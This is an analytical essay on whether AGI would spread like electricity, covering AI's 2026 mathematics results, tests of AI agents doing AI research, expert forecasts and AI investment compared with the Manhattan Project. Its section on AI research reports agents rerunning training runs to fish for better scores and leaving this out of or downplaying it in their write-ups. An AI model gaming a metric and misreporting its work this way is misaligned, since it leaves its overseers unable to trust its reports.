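Critics of the normal technology view argue that the most important difference between AGI and electricity is that AGI could help firms adopt it. It could write the software a firm needs, plan its reorganization and train its staff, whereas people had to redesign factories to make use of the dynamo. It took decades to build up the supply of experienced engineers that David described, but a company could make as many copies of an AI with the same knowledge as its computers could run.

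This reply is convincing where a shortage of expertise causes the delay, but much weaker where people lack permission or agreement. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems with not modernizing it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in competitive fields such as law, both sides may use AI to produce more work for each other, with little benefit to society. Persuasive AI advisers might help break some of these deadlocks, but people who benefit from the deadlocks could use such advisers too.

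The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only remaining fundamental disagreement is whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. Theahura suggests that companies could pay people to record themselves doing any task and train the next model on the recordings. This is a plausible route to AGI, but theahura misstates the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that effects would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly.

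A related objection is that firms would need to reorganize less for AI workers than for a new tool. A firm that hires an accountant does not rebuild its office, and an AI accountant could use the same email, documents and software as a human one. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of such drop-in replacements and think they would still need careful testing and integration.

Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors without redesigning anything else. But power was a small part of a factory's costs, while wages are the largest cost of many offices. Replacing office workers could therefore save a great deal even before anyone redesigned the work, and redesign would bring further gains. When systems still make unpredictable mistakes, the need for supervision uses up much of the saving. An AI as reliable as a skilled employee would need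 little more supervision than the employee did, so the potential saving on wages is a much stronger objection to forecasts that AGI would spread slowly than to similar forecasts about the AI of 2025 or 2026.

One post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, asks what work would be left for people. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. If machines take over mental work too, the change would be bigger than even the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would specify what AI should do and supervise it. That is plausible as long as people do this better than AI would, which AGI would put in doubt, and slow diffusion would only delay the problem.

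### The harm that normal technologies do

Other critics point out that technologies can spread gradually and still do great harm. Cars took decades to become common, and crashes now kill more than a million people a year. Coal powered the Industrial Revolution and began to warm the climate long before most governments tried to limit it.

This view fails as an objection to the thesis itself, because Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the thesis. They expect AI to cause harms similar to those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and they stress that social effects are hard to predict. They favour resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them, over trying to prevent every harm in advance.

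The history of electricity gives more reason to doubt their confidence that people would stay in control. They expect AI's effects to come through "millions of boring little business process adaptations". Each adaptation could be sensible and easy to reverse, yet together they could leave firms and governments unable to function without AI systems that nobody fully understood. People came to depend on electricity in much this way, and their dependence became practically irreversible without anyone ever making a single decision to accept it. It never threatened human control because electric motors have no aims. Whether relying on AGI would be as safe depends on how well people could align and supervise it, and a slow spread would give them more time to learn how.

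## What AI has changed so far and what forecasters expect

If AGI is going to speed up growth, AI should start making discoveries and taking over AI research before national income changes. If AI instead spreads slowly, as electricity did, its abilities should run far ahead of its effects on ordinary work. The view that AGI would settle the long-run future also depends on AI improving quickly, but it is harder to test before AGI exists.

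By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics and sharply increased the number of software flaws found. It could not yet carry out a whole AI research project to a professional standard.

### The mathematics of 2026

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorized almost every known fact but had not, as far as he knew, made a single discovery. This was out of date by 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. That summer the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample that disproves the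 Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials, in three or more dimensions.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI solved a harder problem, one of the seven "Millennium" problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture. The new result concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth under these equations. OpenAI showed that the solution can break down, or "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

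About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated them but did not contribute as experts in the subject. The agents' combined running time was about a century. The computing for this one theorem cost at least $10 million, or about $11 for each hour that an agent ran.

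In October OpenAI released more than 700 results at once. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that a standard estimate of how many prime numbers lie below a given number is never far wrong. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

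The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs, and it could be wrong only if all those programs shared an unnoticed bug. Nobody has yet explained it in ordinary mathematical prose. Alpöge's own attempt passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

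These results are large and lasting within mathematics, but it is less clear how much they depended on AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, people would have solved the problem at about the same time anyway. The Navier-Stokes problem was also close to being solved. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his progress with Alpöge only hours before OpenAI's announcement, and their project built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. But such coincidences don't explain hundreds of results in a single month. AI's main effect has been on the pace of mathematics, and the two famous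 theorems may be the least useful evidence of that effect.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

It takes a computer little work to determine whether a proof in Lean is valid, so a low success rate is tolerable. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 10,000 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will identify any proof that works. Without a checker, an expert would have to judge 10,000 plausible papers, which would take about 40 working years at one paper a day. Developers can also use the checker's results to train the next model.

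Most science has no such checker. Chemists, physicists and biologists judge the quality of one another's work, and a new drug or material has to be tested, which takes time however good the idea is. A proof may also be worth less than it seems if nobody understands it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The 17 million lines may contain such ideas, but mathematicians still have to extract them.

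*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public records from August 2026, plots discoveries over time in many fields and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. The sharpest change was in software security, where a researcher can often confirm a flaw by running the program.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
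| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI systems or firms that use them found most of the extra flaws in OpenSSL and cURL, but only a small share of those recorded for Firefox and Microsoft. The flaws were less serious on average. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose 10%, although exploitation can lag behind discovery by months or years.

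The survey found no clear acceleration in several fields where a computer can score every attempt, so easy checking can't be the whole explanation. The chess program Stockfish was improving by about 50 rating points a year, much as it had since 2013. People competing to train a small language model as fast as possible had accepted five contributions from AI, which made up a fairly small share of the progress. The survey suggests that people may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws, or that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms to themselves. The second possibility matters more for an intelligence explosion, since a feedback loop inside a company could be well under way before outsiders saw any sign of it.

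### AI doing AI research

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents could do AI research from beginning to end. In both, the agents worked on a problem that people had recently solved, without being given the solution.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then marked the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

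| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. They then dismissed those ideas based on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Each had to send drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6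 Sol and different supporting software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Two team members, Kapoor and Narayanan, are the best-known advocates of the normal technology view, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the work. But the scores are so low that these biases probably did not decide the outcome.

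The second experiment measured success with a number, so the result depended little on a reviewer's taste. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently to be in the training data of the two models in the main test. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access.

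GPT-5.6 Sol produced a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous reading, its gain was 35% of SDPO's, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its own. Anyone using these agents for research would have had to check every result, which removes much of the benefit.

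Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better, but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the paper's text. A lack of ideas was therefore only part of the problem. The models also struggled to carry out an idea that others had already shown to work.

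These results count against the claim that an intelligence explosion had begun by the autumn of 2026, but they are weaker evidence about when one might begin. Owen and Bye report exceptionally fast progress, with recent models scoring far better than those available a year earlier would have. Companies can also benefit from agents that cannot write a whole paper. Much of AI research is making systems cheaper or faster, and companies already use agents for this work, which a computer can score.

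Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick progress on such tasks but doubt that it will lead to explosive progress overall, because of the bottleneck argument, which they apply to a single research project. If agents did half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole project would go only about twice as fast, but if they did 99% of the work at that speed, it would go about 50 times as fast.

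### Work, jobs and growth

Paid work is more like open-ended research than like proving theorems. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. A model that cannot replace the staff of one office is not AGI in the sense of matching skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, even if it does well in number theory.

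Economic forecasts differ far less about the 2020s than about the decades after. Modest early growth would be consistent with the views of Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect firms to reorganize slowly, and of Charles Jones, who expects bottlenecks to delay the gains. Daron Acemoglu forecast roughly that. Only the fastest forecasts, such as Jones and Tonetti's scenario in which growth passes 6% a year by 2030, would soon look doubtful if growth did not rise noticeably.

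Usage figures alone are a poor guide to AI's effect on productivity, because that effect also depends on how much AI helps the people using it. In November 2024 Americans used generative AI in about 4.1% of their working hours, according to the baseline in a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts. The median expert expected 18% by 2030. If every one of those hours brought the 14% saving that Acemoglu assumed, AI would have raised productivity by a total of about 0.6% by late 2024 and about 2.5% by 2030. The difference is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the statistics. If AI instead halved the time that the same work took, the total gain by 2030 would be about 10%, which economists would notice.

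Predictions about jobs are further apart. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That August Elon Musk predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier trends continued, which would leave about 4.5% fewer white-collar jobs than the trend implies. That shortfall would be serious for people starting their careers, but it could happen without mass layoffs if firms hired fewer people.

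Experts expected some technologies to spread faster than others. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of American rides booked through apps at the end of 2024, and the median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030. Drug trials take years, and the median expert expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 25% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts expected at least 50%, and another quarter expected 10% or less.

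Investors are betting on larger effects. Romero notes that Anthropic's stock market flotation was the biggest in history. But a share price is another forecast, and it concerns one company's profits more than a country's income.

### The expert panel

The forecasts of AI use, jobs and drugs come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The institute asks the same people for numerical forecasts about AI every month over three years. At the launch, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of those from industry worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also asks about 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

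The experts on the panel disagree a great deal, but their profession does little to predict their forecasts. The institute compared the groups of experts in 408 ways and found a statistically significant difference in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The panel does not show economists to be more sceptical than the other experts, despite their interest in bottlenecks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

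In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel again forecast how high AI will rank on Nate Silver's technological Richter scale by 2040, as it had in its first round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average probabilities.

| Level by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
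| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The average expert therefore gives AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity, a 35% chance of ranking with farming or higher, and a 30% chance of ranking lower. Among experts who answered both times, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The mean rose more among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and barely changed among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. Because each level represents an effect ten times larger than the one below it, the experts' rise of 0.2 corresponds to an effect about 60% larger.

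An average level hides how much of AI's expected effect depends on the least likely outcome in the table. If each level literally has ten times the force of the one below, a technology at level 10 has a hundred times the force of one at level 8. The 11% chance of level 10 then accounts for about four fifths of AI's expected effect, and the 35% chance of level 8 for less than 3%. Silver's levels are too rough for these proportions to be exact, but the imbalance explains how two people can accept the same forecast and draw opposite conclusions, if one plans for the most likely outcome and the other for the outcome with the most at stake.

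The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that the job involves.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

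The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. People often quote such dates without mentioning that they assume agreement before 2100. Once the 20% chance of no agreement is included, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

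This definition is more demanding than most. A system would not qualify if it matched typical lawyers, accountants and engineers but not the best tenth of them, or if it was brilliant but too expensive. That may help explain why experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking at least as high as farming by 2040, though their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other combines medians. Even so, many experts seem to think AI could be a turning point of the largest kind before anyone builds AGI, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued it could.

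The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one early result in its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and condenses years of research into days, best matched the world. The average answer was 23%, which the institute published as a 23% chance of the scenario. But every panelist could have answered 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected both documents. The AGI question also concerns the panel's future opinion, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its answers are probabilities.

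### How the forecasts have done

Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but a few forecasts can already be compared with what happened.

| Forecast | When made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | August–September 2025 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: 10% chance of a further Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 | 2026 | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November |
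| Experts: by the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success | April–May 2026 | A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| Elon Musk: AI increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | December 2024 | It did not |

The first forecast was worse than it looks. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the forecast from 277 experts was a 60% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2040, a period of more than fifteen years. It happened in the first year. If the experts thought the event equally likely in each year, they gave that year a chance of about 6%. Those who expected AI to improve over time should have given it less. The most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less for the whole period, which implies about 2% a year at most.

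AI has repeatedly advanced faster than forecasters expected, which is stronger evidence against their forecasts than a single surprise would be, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that results on hard programming problems had outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts by late 2025. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The forecast about software tasks also assumed a slowdown. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, but at the pace Tadepalli reports for task lengths since 2023, a system at 3.1 hours would reach eight hours in about six months.

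Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who read their six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd has some stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but reports that the forecasts made then were also too slow.

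This record is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's median of 2050. The panel also answered before the main events of the year. The eighth round closed nine days before OpenAI announced its unit distance result, so the mean of 8.06 doesn't reflect that result or later developments in mathematics.

Experts' underestimates of AI's progress are a weaker reason to raise forecasts of its effect on society, because nearly all of them concern its performance in tests, mathematics or programming, where progress has been fastest. Experts who ranked AI with electricity may have done so because they expected firms, hospitals and governments to change slowly, and AI's success in mathematics is not evidence against that. The panel's 2030 forecasts for AI-assisted working hours, white-collar jobs and self-driving taxis will be a better test of whether experts have underestimated AI's effects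 as well as its abilities.

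## AGI compared with the Manhattan Project, Apollo and other large projects

People who expect AGI to be a turning point often compare the effort to build it with the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, or with Apollo, which put people on the Moon. They may mean that AGI will cost as much, that building it is the same kind of task, or that it will matter as much to history. A project can resemble Apollo in one of these ways but not the others.

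It therefore helps to record a project's inputs, character and effects separately. The inputs are money and years, and money is easiest to compare as a share of GDP. A project's character depends on whether the underlying science was settled when it began, how clear the goal was, whether there was a rival, how secret the work was and who owned it. Its effects are judged by the criteria of size, persistence, contingency and speed.

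### What past projects cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in the dollars of about 2019, when Martin and Halina made the conversion in their essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, which The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* converts to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

Conversions like these vary widely. Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, put Apollo at $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, or about $98 billion over fourteen years, according to Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*. Prices rose by about half between 2008 and 2025, so this comes to less than $150 billion in 2025 dollars, under half of The Planetary Society's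 figure. The rest of the gap must come from differences in what the sources include in Apollo and which price index they use.

Measuring spending as a share of GDP avoids the problem of price indexes and shows how much of its income a country was willing to give up. The Congressional Research Service report gives about 0.4% of American GDP for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo in their peak years. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) gives the same figure for the Manhattan Project but 0.8% for Apollo.

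The lower of the two Apollo figures, 0.4% of GDP, is the right one for the cost of reaching the Moon, because the 0.8% covers everything NASA spent, including its weather satellites and planetary probes. Apollo itself accounted for a little over half of NASA's spending from 1960 to 1973. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* lists $3.3 billion for the programme in 1966, or 0.4% of that year's American GDP of roughly $815 billion.

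Other famous scientific projects were far cheaper than Manhattan or Apollo. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper on how governments might race to build AGI, Levin and Maas collected their yearly costs. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, cost about $400 million a year. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, was expected to average just under $2 billion. A programme on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo would have cost about $80 billion a year in 2020, or 200 times as much as the Human Genome Project.

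| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Human Genome Project | Large Hadron Collider | ITER | Pursuit of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | $2 billion in total, at 1940s prices | $25.8 billion in total, at the prices of the time | About $400 million a year | About $475 million a year | Just under $2 billion a year, as planned in 2020 | About $840 billion a year for all American data centres and their equipment |
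| **Share of US GDP** | About 0.4% at peak | About 0.4% at peak | About 0.002% | About 0.002% | About 0.01% | About 2.5% |
| **Years** | 3 to the first bombs | 8 from Kennedy's commitment to the first landing | 13 | About 10 to build | 12 planned; unfinished | No agreed start or end |
| **Science at the outset** | Largely settled | Largely settled | Method known but slow | Mature theory to test | Principles known, but untested at this scale | Methods that work, without a theory of intelligence |
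| **Goal** | A working bomb | A person on the Moon and back | A complete sequence | The Higgs boson and other new particles | More energy from fusion than the heating puts in | Disputed |
| **Rival** | Nazi Germany, or so the Allies feared | The Soviet Union | Celera, a private company | The Tevatron, an American collider | Private fusion companies | Other companies and states |
| **Secrecy** | Strict | Mostly open | Open | Open | Open | Commercial secrets beside published models |
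| **Owner** | US government | US government | Public consortium | CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory | Seven partners, including the EU | Many private companies |
| **Who has to adopt the result** | One government | One government | Researchers and doctors | Physicists | Energy companies, eventually | Firms and people throughout the economy |
| **Main change** | War and relations between great powers | Prestige, engineering and space flight | Genetics and parts of medicine | Particle physics | None yet | Not yet known |

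The GDP shares for the three scientific projects are yearly averages rather than peaks, and they compare the whole cost with American GDP even though several countries paid. ITER's figure also assumes a schedule that the project has fallen years behind. These limitations make little difference to the comparison, because the Manhattan Project and Apollo took about 40 times ITER's share of GDP and about 200 times that of the other two.

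### Spending on AI

The AGI column needs more care because nobody keeps accounts for "the pursuit of AGI". In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts American investment in data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is about six times the peak share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

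Much of that spending would have happened without the AI boom, since companies were already buying servers for websites, video and office software. Furman finds that by the third quarter of 2026 the total exceeded its 2015 to 2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP, which is still three times the Manhattan Project's peak. He also assumes that three quarters of the extra investment was imported, mainly as computers, so American workers and factories supplied only about 0.3% of GDP. By that measure, the boom has so far used a slightly smaller share of American output than the Manhattan Project, which spent most of its money at home.

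The largest estimate comes from *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution in which Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects $10.3 trillion of investment in American AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. A one-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computing equipment. In his central scenario, developers complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion at that price. The rest of the $10.3 trillion covers rising costs and early work on sites that open after 2032.

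Van Nieuwerburgh compares this with earlier American building booms, but his figures for those booms changed between drafts, as the table shows. The March figures come from his earlier version. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports the later figures for railways and telecoms, and 许's *史上最大投资潮*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports those for canals, electrification and highways.

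| Boom | Average share of GDP a year, March 2026 draft | September 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | Not given | 0.66% |
| Railways, late 19th century | 2.4% | 2.24% |
| Electrification, early 20th century | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways, from the 1950s | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

AI comes first in both drafts, but in less than six months its lead over the railways grew from about 17% to 62%, and the estimate for electrification fell by more than half. EconoTimes reports that Van Nieuwerburgh told an interviewer he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock. The projection for AI also depends on economic growth. If AI raised real growth to 4% a year, the same spending would come to about 3% of GDP,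 according to 许. It seems safe to say that the projected AI boom is at least as large as the railway boom, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

### Why the figures are not like for like

An average of 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, suggests an effort nine times as large. In one respect this understates the difference, because 0.4% is a peak and 3.63% is an average over eight years. Eight years at that rate add up to 29% of one year's GDP, while the whole Manhattan Project cost about 1% and Apollo about 3%.

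In other respects, the comparison overstates the scale of AI investment. The Manhattan Project's total is money already spent, whereas most of the $10.3 trillion is forecast spending on buildings that don't exist. The scenario already assumes that developers will never complete 227 gigawatts, or 43%, of the capacity it considers. A recession, an electricity shortage or disappointing products could raise that share.

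Investors in data centres also expect a financial return, whereas the governments that paid for Manhattan and Apollo did not. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reports for Axios that the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year, roughly 9% of GDP, within six years to earn a 10% return. Revenue on that scale can come only from customers, so most of the capacity will have to serve them by answering questions, writing software and running other firms' programs. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft assumes that 70% of a typical AI campus's capacity would go to training, but it does so to price one site's equipment, so the figure is weak evidence of how the whole country will use its computers.

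The railways are therefore the closer comparison for the Brookings figure, because they too were a network that private investors built to serve paying customers. The Manhattan Project is better compared with what companies spend on research and on training their most advanced models. That spending is only part of the investment figures, which don't list it separately.

### How private companies came to afford it

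Few people foresaw that private companies could spend this much. Levin and Maas described a Manhattan-scale AGI project as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of projects in 2020. They thought it would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and possible only for several of the richest states. At the time, no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, and only five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion.

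Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their total to pass $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their businesses generate. They increasingly rely on outside lenders and investors. Meta's Hyperion data centre alone will cost about $30 billion, as much as the entire Manhattan Project by Martin and Halina's conversion.

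Levin and Maas seem to have been wrong to picture AGI as a research goal that would earn nothing until somebody reached it. Companies could sell language models long before the models matched skilled people at most cognitive work, and the chips that train a model can also run it for users. A bomb project has no such intermediate products, because an unfinished bomb is useless.

They also suggested using investment to judge whether AGI was close. If any group could show convincingly that it was within reach, they argued, investors would be putting in far more money than they were in 2020. By that test, the spending of 2026 suggests that AGI is coming soon. But this is weaker evidence than they had in mind, because investors who expected only profitable software, not AGI, might buy the same data centres.

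### What a national project would add

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before rivals did. Berg and Ho estimated what such a programme could do if it pooled the private sector's computers and spent a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project in the 1940s or Apollo in the 1960s.

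They took the higher Apollo figure, all of NASA's 0.8%, which came to $244 billion a year in 2025. Spending that for three years would pay for a training run of the following size, measured in floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64×10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹

- **0.8** is the share of the budget that goes on hardware.
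- **1 + 1.3 + 1.3²** covers three years of purchases, with chips improving by 30% a year for the same price.
- **2.2×10¹⁰** is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys.
- **8.64×10⁶** is the number of seconds in 100 days.
- **0.4** is the fraction of the chips' capacity that training actually uses.
- **2** allows for a faster, less precise form of arithmetic.

A second method extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies and gave 3×10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on about 2×10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could arrange this by giving the project priority over other users.

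Private investment has since passed the budget Berg and Ho imagined. The government could still help by consolidating American computing power, which is divided among competing companies. Berg and Ho calculate that putting it under one organisation would multiply the largest project's share by four or five, and they judge that this alone would bring progress in scale forward by about a year. This gain is modest and concerns only the size of a training run. They also assume ample political support and note that large runs require preliminary experiments that take time. Their calculation does not show that a run of 2×10²⁹ operations would produce AGI.

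### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, reject the Manhattan Project as a model for AGI because the project had an observable goal and an immediate effect. Its builders tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and everyone present knew that it worked. Three weeks later the United States destroyed Hiroshima with another bomb. AGI has no agreed test, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its effects would not be immediate.

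The atomic bomb seems to have been unusual, even among inventions with a clear moment of success, because its first version was useful. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change, argues that the first version of a technology is almost always of little practical use. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took a whole day to send a short message and failed within three weeks. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing. The first nuclear weapon was the clearest exception. Its makers needed something they could use at once, and they were working in secret with very little uranium or plutonium to spare, so they solved the practical problems before they tested it. These claims are one researcher's impressions, which he says he has not checked rigorously.

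AGI may follow neither pattern. A company that already sells AI to millions of people has strong reasons to make each new model usable on release, so the first system to qualify as AGI would probably be more useful than the first telegraph cable. But unlike the atomic bomb, which had no near-equivalent a month earlier, it would come after a model that was nearly as good, and users might notice only another improvement.

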